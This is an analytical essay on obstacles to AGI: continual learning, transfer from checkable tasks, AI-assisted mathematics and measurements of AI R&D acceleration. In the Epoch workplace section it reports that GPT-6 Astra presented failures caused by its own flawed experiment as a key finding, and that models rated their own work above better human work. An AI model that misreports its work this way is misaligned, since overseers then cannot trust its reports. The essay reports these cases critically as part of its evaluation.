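Developers could keep updating the model's weights by training it on each day's work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new can erode abilities it already had.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its output is the number of cuts to make per minute, which is a + b for full interviews and a alone for trailers. Interviews need 2 cuts per minute, and the model gets them right with a = 1 and b = 1. Its developer then trains it on trailers, which need 3. Training raises a to 3 but leaves b at 1, because b doesn't affect the output for trailers. The model now makes 4 cuts per minute in interviews. It had the capacity for both skills, since a = 3 and b = −1 gets both right, but the trailer data contained no information about what b should be.

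One remedy, called replay, mixes old examples with the new ones, which would lead the toy model to the right answer. But replay needs the original data, and a customer who wants to train a model rarely has it. Elastic weight consolidation, another common remedy, needs only a measure Fᵢ of how much each old weight mattered. Training then minimizes

new error + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight θᵢ and λ sets how strongly to protect it. In the toy model both weights mattered equally. If λ and both values of F are 1 and the new error is (a − 3)²/2, training stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The model makes 2 cuts in trailers instead of 3, and 3 in interviews instead of 2, so it has half learned the new skill and half forgotten the old one. Researchers call this the tension between plasticity, the ability to absorb new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones.

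*DYNA* (2026) stores new facts outside the model, in a graph of how things are related. This prevents catastrophic forgetting only because the model itself never changes.

### What happens after hundreds of updates

In September 2026, Patel discussed these problems with three people who train models: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who wrote the essay about amnesiacs with Partridge and heads model training at Baseten. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation, O'Neill said that a model given small, repeated updates for a single company or task starts to lose general abilities after a few hundred rounds. He had seen this both with training on examples of good answers and with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student model's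 own attempts.

O'Neill said that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little knowledge. Millidge's account of why reinforcement learning works so well helps explain this. A model imitating a worked solution has to match every token, and most of those tokens are noise. Reinforcement learning gives the model a single bit, right or wrong, without that noise.

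One bit is very little for teaching facts. A model with a prediction loss of 0.76 nats per token receives about 1,100 bits from a thousand-token document, though they are noisy. If the model gives the name of the podcast's new sponsor a probability of one in a million, it would have to guess about a million times to earn a reward. So the method that best preserves old skills is badly suited to teaching a model what changed at work last week.

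Millidge thought companies keep training new base models because of the tension between plasticity and stability. If they trained the same one forever, he said, it would level off. There is good evidence for this from smaller networks. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks and found that the networks became worse at learning, with accuracy on each new task falling from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. The team largely prevented this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton now says ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That goes further than the 2024 experiments, which mainly showed that a network could stay able to learn new tasks, because such a network can still forget old ones.

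Other researchers have reduced forgetting in language models. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large set of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. They updated just the slots most specific to the new facts. After ordinary training, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. With their method, the model learned as much, but the score fell by only 11%. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin has since co-founded Engram, which aims to put what a team knows into a model's weights so that the model has the kind of knowledge of a company that an employee gains over several years.

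A large share of forgetting may come from damage to a model's output embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to score each possible next token. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) froze different parts of models during further training and found that the damage was concentrated in the output embeddings of words that the new data rarely used. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others, so a model training on Korean text keeps lowering the scores of English words that never appear. A small change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven setups, in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, without slowing the new learning. Combined with replay, it removed 80% in one Korean experiment. The fix has to operate during training, because repairing the damaged embeddings afterward recovered less than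 5%.

These improvements are real, and they came from modifying ordinary language models. But the tests covered only one or a few rounds of training, while the problem O'Neill describes starts after hundreds. If each update erases 0.5% of an old skill and the losses compound, about 22% of the skill remains after 300 updates.

### How well notes and long contexts work

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier. He thought that broad training and what a model can learn within a long context might be enough for most of what AGI requires. Researchers have since tested how much models learn from context.

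Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six series of tasks in which experience should help. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. A model that remembers this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and it has to unlearn some of what it knew. The researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier tasks and calculated

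gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has closed 15 of the 60 missing points, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%, but only 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. Mem0, a dedicated memory system, gave GPT-5.4 about the same gain as plain context. Another, ACE, gave it less than half as much at over three times the cost. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the dedicated memory systems showed no clear advantage over plain context.

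The tension between plasticity and stability also appeared here, although no weights changed. When a task's conditions shifted, Sonnet retained more of what it had learned with notes but adapted faster with the full record. Systems also repeated early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. Keeping knowledge outside the weights protects the model's old skills, but the system still needs a way to select which old beliefs to drop. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, so their results don't show whether one would do better.

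A harder test uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that takes a person two to four hours to play through. Models play it repeatedly and can keep notes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no improvement over up to 30 playthroughs. The models took needless damage and kept choosing similar decks when they should have tried others.

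That title was out of date within months. Epoch AI now gives a model either ten playthroughs or two and compares the results. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, the extra practice added two to three objectives out of 21 to the scores of several leading models, and five to Claude Opus 5.5's in one setting. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had also used that card, and Epoch AI has since banned it.

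The notes remain a weak point. An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in them and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch also stopped testing models on 18 playthroughs because they gained little more than they did from ten. Ten playthroughs take a person roughly a working week, while the editor keeps improving for six months. Nobody has shown that a model with notes can keep improving for that long.

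Patel's podcast provides anecdotal evidence both ways. A sponsor's message on the page of his September discussion describes how his team's AI agent uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and propose clips for him to review. The message is an advertisement, but it describes an agent using notes to do part of the job that he had said models couldn't learn. Two months later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said that GPT-6 could solve famous open problems in mathematics "but it can't be my video editor".

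### Retraining more often

Developers can also shorten the time between versions. O'Neill's example was Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor. Every five hours its makers test an updated version on an internal benchmark, release it if it has improved, and discard it otherwise. Discarding bad versions guards against forgetting, at least for abilities the benchmark covers.

The three researchers expected the gap between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, had described a similar path in reply to Patel's 2025 essay, with developers adding a round of training every week and later every day. But no company can train a base model from scratch in an hour, so hourly versions would have to be small updates to the same base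 model. In under two weeks, a model updated hourly would reach the 300 updates at which O'Neill says forgetting sets in. Frequent updates therefore depend on reducing forgetting, or on starting again from a new base model often enough to avoid it.

Retraining one model for everybody also doesn't give it the editor's kind of knowledge. A company can't put one client's unreleased interviews into weights that also serve that client's competitors, so each client would need its own weights or a small add-on to the shared ones. But copies of a model can pool what they learn wherever privacy allows, which human employees can't do. Patel thinks a model that learned from all its jobs at once might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. Epoch notes that such a model would also be harder to check for dangerous abilities before release, because it could acquire them later.

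Researchers disagree about whether learning on the job requires a new paradigm. Sutton thinks it does, and according to Patel's summary he expects an architecture that learns as it works and needs no special training phase. Greenblatt, replying to Patel in 2025, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning does the same. He thought models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problem, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

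### How much data people need

A model that never forgot anything would still be a poor editor if it needed 100,000 corrections to learn what a human editor learns from a hundred. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 13, while a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has processed more than 200,000 times as many.

One reply is that children also see, hear and touch, and by LeCun's count a four-year-old has already taken in as many bytes of data as a language model. Another is that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison would include that experience too. If pretraining is the equivalent of evolution, as Karpathy suggested, the editor's six months should be compared with the much smaller amount of data a model needs after pretraining.

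Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and walk so easily. But reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from little data. He infers that people have a better way of learning than models do. The genome is too small to hold many facts, so evolution is better seen as the source of that way of learning than as extra data. That explains why people need so little data, but models still need more.

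The amount of data a model needs after pretraining matters most to the companies, because they pay for pretraining once and can then copy the result. The gap between models and people on this measure has narrowed. Patel said in November that people differ from current AI in how quickly they master new video games. But ARC Prize had already found that Astra needed fewer interactions than the human baseline on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 when a harness preserved the model's reasoning. Astra learned those games within its context, though, and its weights did not change.

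Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations of computation, so a training run of 10^26 uses about 300 times as much. He argues that if models learned as efficiently as the best people for the same computation, the companies could already build something vastly superhuman. He expects the companies to automate AI research before models learn that efficiently, by giving them far more data and practice than any person gets. This should work for skills that a model can practice millions of times. But an editor learns one host's taste from perhaps a few hundred remarks a year, and more computing power won't increase that number.

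## Whether success on checkable problems carries over to other work

A model that is learning to prove theorems can have a proof checker test its work a million times a day. Language models have improved fastest where such feedback is plentiful. Much of the companies' strategy depends on the assumption that skill gained from proofs and tested code will also help with work that people judge by taste (such as podcast editing), work that depends on knowing the circumstances, and work whose results take years to appear.

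### Why a reliable score matters

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, ideally one that is easy to compute, immediate and hard to game. The proof-checking language Lean provides such a score. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so a model gains nothing by sounding confident. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. Such training is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

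Suppose a developer wants a model to advise companies on whether to enter a new market. The developer might hope that a model that has worked through millions of proofs has learned to break a problem into parts, test its own reasoning and give up on an approach that isn't working, and that these habits will improve its business advice too. The developer could instead score the advice itself. Experts might write a rubric, a list of things good advice should contain, and another model could check the advice against each item.

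The companies don't need both skill transfer and good scores for most jobs. If skills transfer well enough from checkable problems, nobody has to score work such as business advice. Skills don't have to transfer if developers can build good scores for most jobs, although somebody has to build and maintain a score for each one.

Such a score can be quite bad and still be useful. Suppose a grader picks the better of two reports only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are random. It is then right 20 percentage points more often than it is wrong. Because random errors average out with the square root of the number of verdicts, the developer needs roughly 1/0.2² = 25 times as many verdicts as it would from a perfect grader. That is much more grading, but it is possible. Consistent mistakes are much worse. If the grader favors reports that sound certain, training produces a model that sounds certain,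 and more training makes the problem worse. Distant results are difficult to use because the best test of the advice, whether the company does well after following it, takes years, and nobody can repeat the same product launch a thousand times.

A researcher could isolate transfer by training one copy of a model further on only mathematics and code, leaving another copy unchanged, and asking experts to compare the two copies' business advice without knowing which copy wrote it. Comparisons of commercial models can't isolate transfer, because developers also train these models on human ratings and keep improving their pretraining. When a new model gives better advice, its training on mathematics and code may have contributed little to the improvement.

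Even among checkable subjects, a model that leads in one doesn't always lead in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The work took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). A month later, OpenAI released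 706 significant results at once.

A proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, also appeared in October. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean. The result implies other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before.

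The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

extended to complex numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that at every other zero the real part of s is exactly 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. Once x is more than a few thousand, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below it is never wrong by more than √x · ln x / 8π. For x = 10^20, the error is at most about 18 billion, out of more than two billion billion primes.

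On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

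AI models now also score near the maximum on benchmarks of harder mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and Epoch has now declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

This refutes several older claims about language models, including the AI Now Institute's view that they only remix what people have made and the claim that they couldn't use their wide knowledge to make discoveries. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected ideas to find something new. Patel now thinks they do this routinely in mathematics. LeCun's argument that errors must ruin long answers also looks weak given a proof of 17 million lines, although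 Lean could expose mistakes along the way.

But MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work with Claude, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

No one can yet explain the proof, either. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page rival proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps anyone understand the proof. In this project, AI helped produce a historic proof that a computer could check, but the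 AI-assisted attempt to make it readable failed.

### Posing questions and founding fields

In August, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is not the deepest part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and have since automated much of equation solving. Ord expects AI to do the same for proof, but he ranks asking the right questions and founding new fields above it.

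Ord argues that there are too many possible questions to find the good ones by exhaustive search. A line in a journal might hold 80 characters, and with 100 possible symbols in each place, there are 10^160 possible lines, compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Most of the lines are nonsense, but Ord thinks the meaningful statements alone outnumber the particles. Even a machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond, and recognize an interesting one on sight, wouldn't have time to go through them all. Mathematicians somehow come up with good questions without considering most of the bad ones. Ord found very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. He pointed out that without a good measure of the skill, developers also lack a reward for teaching it.

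He also tries to quantify how much of a discovery lies in the question. If a theorem takes 400 bits to state, the corresponding yes-or-no question contains 399 of them, since the answer adds only one. This argument is weak because 399 coin tosses produce just as many bits, so the length of a question is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

The history of mathematics supports him better. Probability theory required nothing that the ancient Greeks lacked, yet nobody developed it until the seventeenth century. Ord thinks somebody could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but people took another two thousand years to think of them.

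Patel replied in November that one could instead describe the same facts as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. He accepts that progress has been lopsided but thinks persistence and an ability to connect neighboring subjects can achieve a great deal on their own. He expects them to matter even more in AI research, where a method is valuable if it works, even without a theory behind it.

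Patel's reply doesn't refute Ord's point that other skills remain. It is a good argument that proving theorems is more than a minor skill, but Ord doesn't think otherwise. How much the remaining skills matter for AGI depends on the job. A programmer often receives a problem from someone else, while a manager or scientist may spend much of the week working out what the problem is.

The Riemann proof could still weaken Ord's case. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If Claude supplied something like that, AI has already done part of what Ord thought only people could do. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether Claude did.

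### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The model has to gather context, use tools and produce a finished piece of work, which Epoch evaluates against the rubric it would use for a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

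In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart so crowded that it communicated very little.

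*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

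The models also ranked their own output above better human work. This is a problem for any developer who hopes to use models as graders, because more training can't average away a consistent mistake like this.

A model that averages 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be meeting the easier requirements, such as suggesting a promising research direction without turning it into a workable experiment. But the pass mark also hides progress. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's newer model closed almost half of its predecessor's remaining gap within weeks, while OpenAI's made no progress on average. Epoch is only one employer, and an unusual one, so its results provide little direct evidence about nursing or sales.

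### What a time horizon measures

METR reports much faster progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

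A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. Such a curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person a little under seven hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. An employer who can't easily check the work may care more about the task length at which the model is 99% reliable.

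The estimates are also imprecise, especially for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in an earlier set, which METR (2026) described in January, took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but how long the tasks take people remains uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

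Multiplying the horizon by ten doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

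Most importantly, a time horizon applies only to the kinds of task used to measure it. METR also tried tasks that can't be scored automatically. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Apparently, a design can meet METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use.

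OpenAI found a similar gap in its own models, which do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with time horizons at 80% success. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's models could reliably do tasks of only about 12 minutes.

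The comparison is indirect, because Naam's expected horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's index of benchmarks, not measured by METR. The measured horizon may also be low because some tasks that employees assign are impossible, or because people give models harder work as the models improve. But such effects would have to be large to explain a factor of 33, and one would expect a difference in this direction if real work is vaguer and depends more on context than benchmark tasks do.

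### Whether judgment is improving too

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks skeptics mistake AI's weaker performance on some tasks for slow improvement. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark that compares models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a demanding law benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

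Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. With the philosophy benchmark, for example, once experts have written down their ratings, a developer can check whether a model agrees with them and train it to do so. This makes it more likely that developers can find good ways to score many kinds of judgment. But rating an argument is easier than producing an original one, and a model trained on experts' ratings would learn their shared blind spots.

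Todd's evidence is much less informative about transfer. He believes that AI does generalize from more checkable to less checkable work, but rising scores in law don't show whether the improvement came from training on proofs, better pretraining or practice on legal tasks. The companies would welcome progress from any of these, but the cause matters for forecasting. If most of the improvement comes from direct practice, models will improve first at jobs for which someone has built a good scoring method, and may take much longer to improve at other jobs.

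### Slow adoption or limited ability

Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people. This could happen even if the benchmarks don't exaggerate what models can do, because a useful technology can take a long time to show results. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories got most of their productivity gains from electricity about forty years after the first power stations, because the factories had to be rebuilt around small electric motors. A company that wants to use AI may likewise have to reorganize its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change how people work together.

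A model that is good enough for a task may still be too expensive to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks.

Hong and colleagues instead offer an explanation based on ability. A model that meets most of an employer's requirements may save very little time, because a person still has to find and fix its mistakes. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If checking a model's draft takes three hours and repairing it takes six, the company saves one hour. If the draft is good enough to need only a half-hour check, the company saves nine and a half. Ability could therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on productivity, then have a large effect soon after it passes the required standard.

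Spending doesn't distinguish well between these explanations. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, even though the best score he cites on the legal benchmark is 16%. Lawyers evidently pay for tools that help with a case but can't complete it. Sales can mislead too. Todd also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that they bring in about 10% of revenue. They therefore earn less than half as much per title as other books, and their number reflects low production costs more than quality.

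A better test is to look at employers that have few obstacles to adopting AI. If reviewers who don't know whether a person or a model did the work accept most of the model's output, but the employer still gives the job to people, then adoption is the bottleneck. If the reviewers keep sending the model's work back, then the model's ability is the bottleneck.

Epoch has strong reasons to use AI models and fairly few obstacles to doing so. When Fable 5.1 became able to make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, Epoch removed the task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work. It hasn't handed over the tasks on which models still fall short. OpenAI and Google also have strong reasons to use their own models and few obstacles, and in their internal data the models succeed reliably only on fairly short tasks. This evidence suggests that the use of AI for open-ended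 work is limited more by the models' ability than by slow adoption, though an ordinary company could well have both problems.

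## Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

Even if critics are right that current models lack something important, such as a way to learn a job from a few hundred corrections, the companies may not need to know how to supply it. If their models become good enough at AI research, the models could find it for them. This is the strategy's fallback assumption, and it helps explain why developers worry less than one might expect about the weaknesses of current models.

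In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, stated the assumption that AI can find the missing ideas itself. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that the companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects many limitations of current systems, including their need for so much data, to "melt away relatively quickly", according to the transcript in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who took the other side, gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would improve itself that dramatically within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

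An AI that can't tell which questions are worth studying might never work out how to build one that can. This objection isn't fatal, since people have written chess programs that play far better than they do. But those programmers could easily see whether their programs were winning.

### Three kinds of progress

Faster engineering makes an existing method cheaper or quicker to run without changing what the model learns. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and test them, is one example. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that it sped up one part of Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. The overall gain was much smaller because that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

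Better methods within the present approach change what a model learns from its training. They include cleverer ways to select data, and the small change to the training algorithm that removed much of the forgetting in Han and colleagues' experiments.

Inventing a new approach would mean finding a different architecture or way of learning, such as one that lets a system retain what it learns from each correction, as people do.

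If more scale and improvements to current methods are enough to reach AGI, AI only has to speed up engineering and make those improvements. If AGI requires a new paradigm, the fallback works only if AI can invent one or help people invent one. Nearly all the evidence so far is about engineering and improvements to current methods.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He changed his mind mostly because of progress in mathematics, where models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years.

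AI has been better at settling conjectures than at creating theories, but Patel thinks this limits it less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value most conjectures for the theories they might lead to, while deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Trying a long list of plausible ideas might be an excellent way to improve a language model, even if it would be a dull way to do mathematics.

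His main example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. It relies on attention, which lets the computation at one point in a text draw on other points. Many researchers had identified attention before then as a way to carry information across long sequences and to train in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues in an unfinished essay that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the most important design in the field was largely a new combination of known parts, which is the kind of discovery Patel thinks models are best at.

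Two years may be a slight overestimate. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, but the transformer also relied on residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals at a steady size. Researchers published those in December 2015 and July 2016, so an inventor in mid-2015 would have needed substitutes for both.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for the example. A researcher in 2016 who knew of 30 promising techniques could have chosen five of them in 142,506 ways, not counting the different ways to fit them together. Most combinations would have been useless. An AI can consider far more of them than a person can, but somebody still has to pay for the training runs that show which ones work. A small training run might also have understated the transformer's advantage over older networks, which grows with scale.

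Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on language models, argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that automation will make experiments much easier but "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". He predicts that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. That work is easy to score, since a computer can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or what an answer costs. He also finds it reasonable to expect automated pretraining research in two or three years, at least for choosing the architecture and data of the current class of models. He expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution.

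The history of the transformer partly supports Lambert and partly counts against him. People had the crucial idea, and optimizing the older networks would not have produced it. But much of the transformer's early appeal was that it trained quickly on parallel hardware. This engineering advantage made it practical to train on a large part of the internet, and the resulting models were different in nature from earlier ones. If agents make experiments as cheap as Lambert expects, people will be able to try many more unusual designs, even if the agents never think of one.

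Patel asked Charlie O'Neill of Baseten why, for technical reasons, the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. O'Neill answered that if the present recipe, a transformer with reinforcement learning, is far from the best learner that could run on a chip, present systems might keep refining their own design and never invent the one that should replace it. Many people assume that once an AI is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, a company can overcome any bottleneck by running hundreds of thousands of copies, but O'Neill said this depends on how far the present recipe is from the best one. Extra copies would help less than the same number of human researchers, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas.

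O'Neill described a possibility, and nobody knows how likely it is. Human researchers aren't ideal learners either, and they got from hand-written rules to the transformer. But they did so as a large, divided community, in which a few people worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought it was a waste of time. A company that points all its agents at the same index of benchmarks would lose that variety of approaches.

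### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

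Their main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier figures, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

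Unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that AI progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could interpret the trend that way.

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI's help it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace. The staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. That fits the suggestion that Anthropic got a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning around then.

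Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz writes that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress gives labor and computing power similar weight, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

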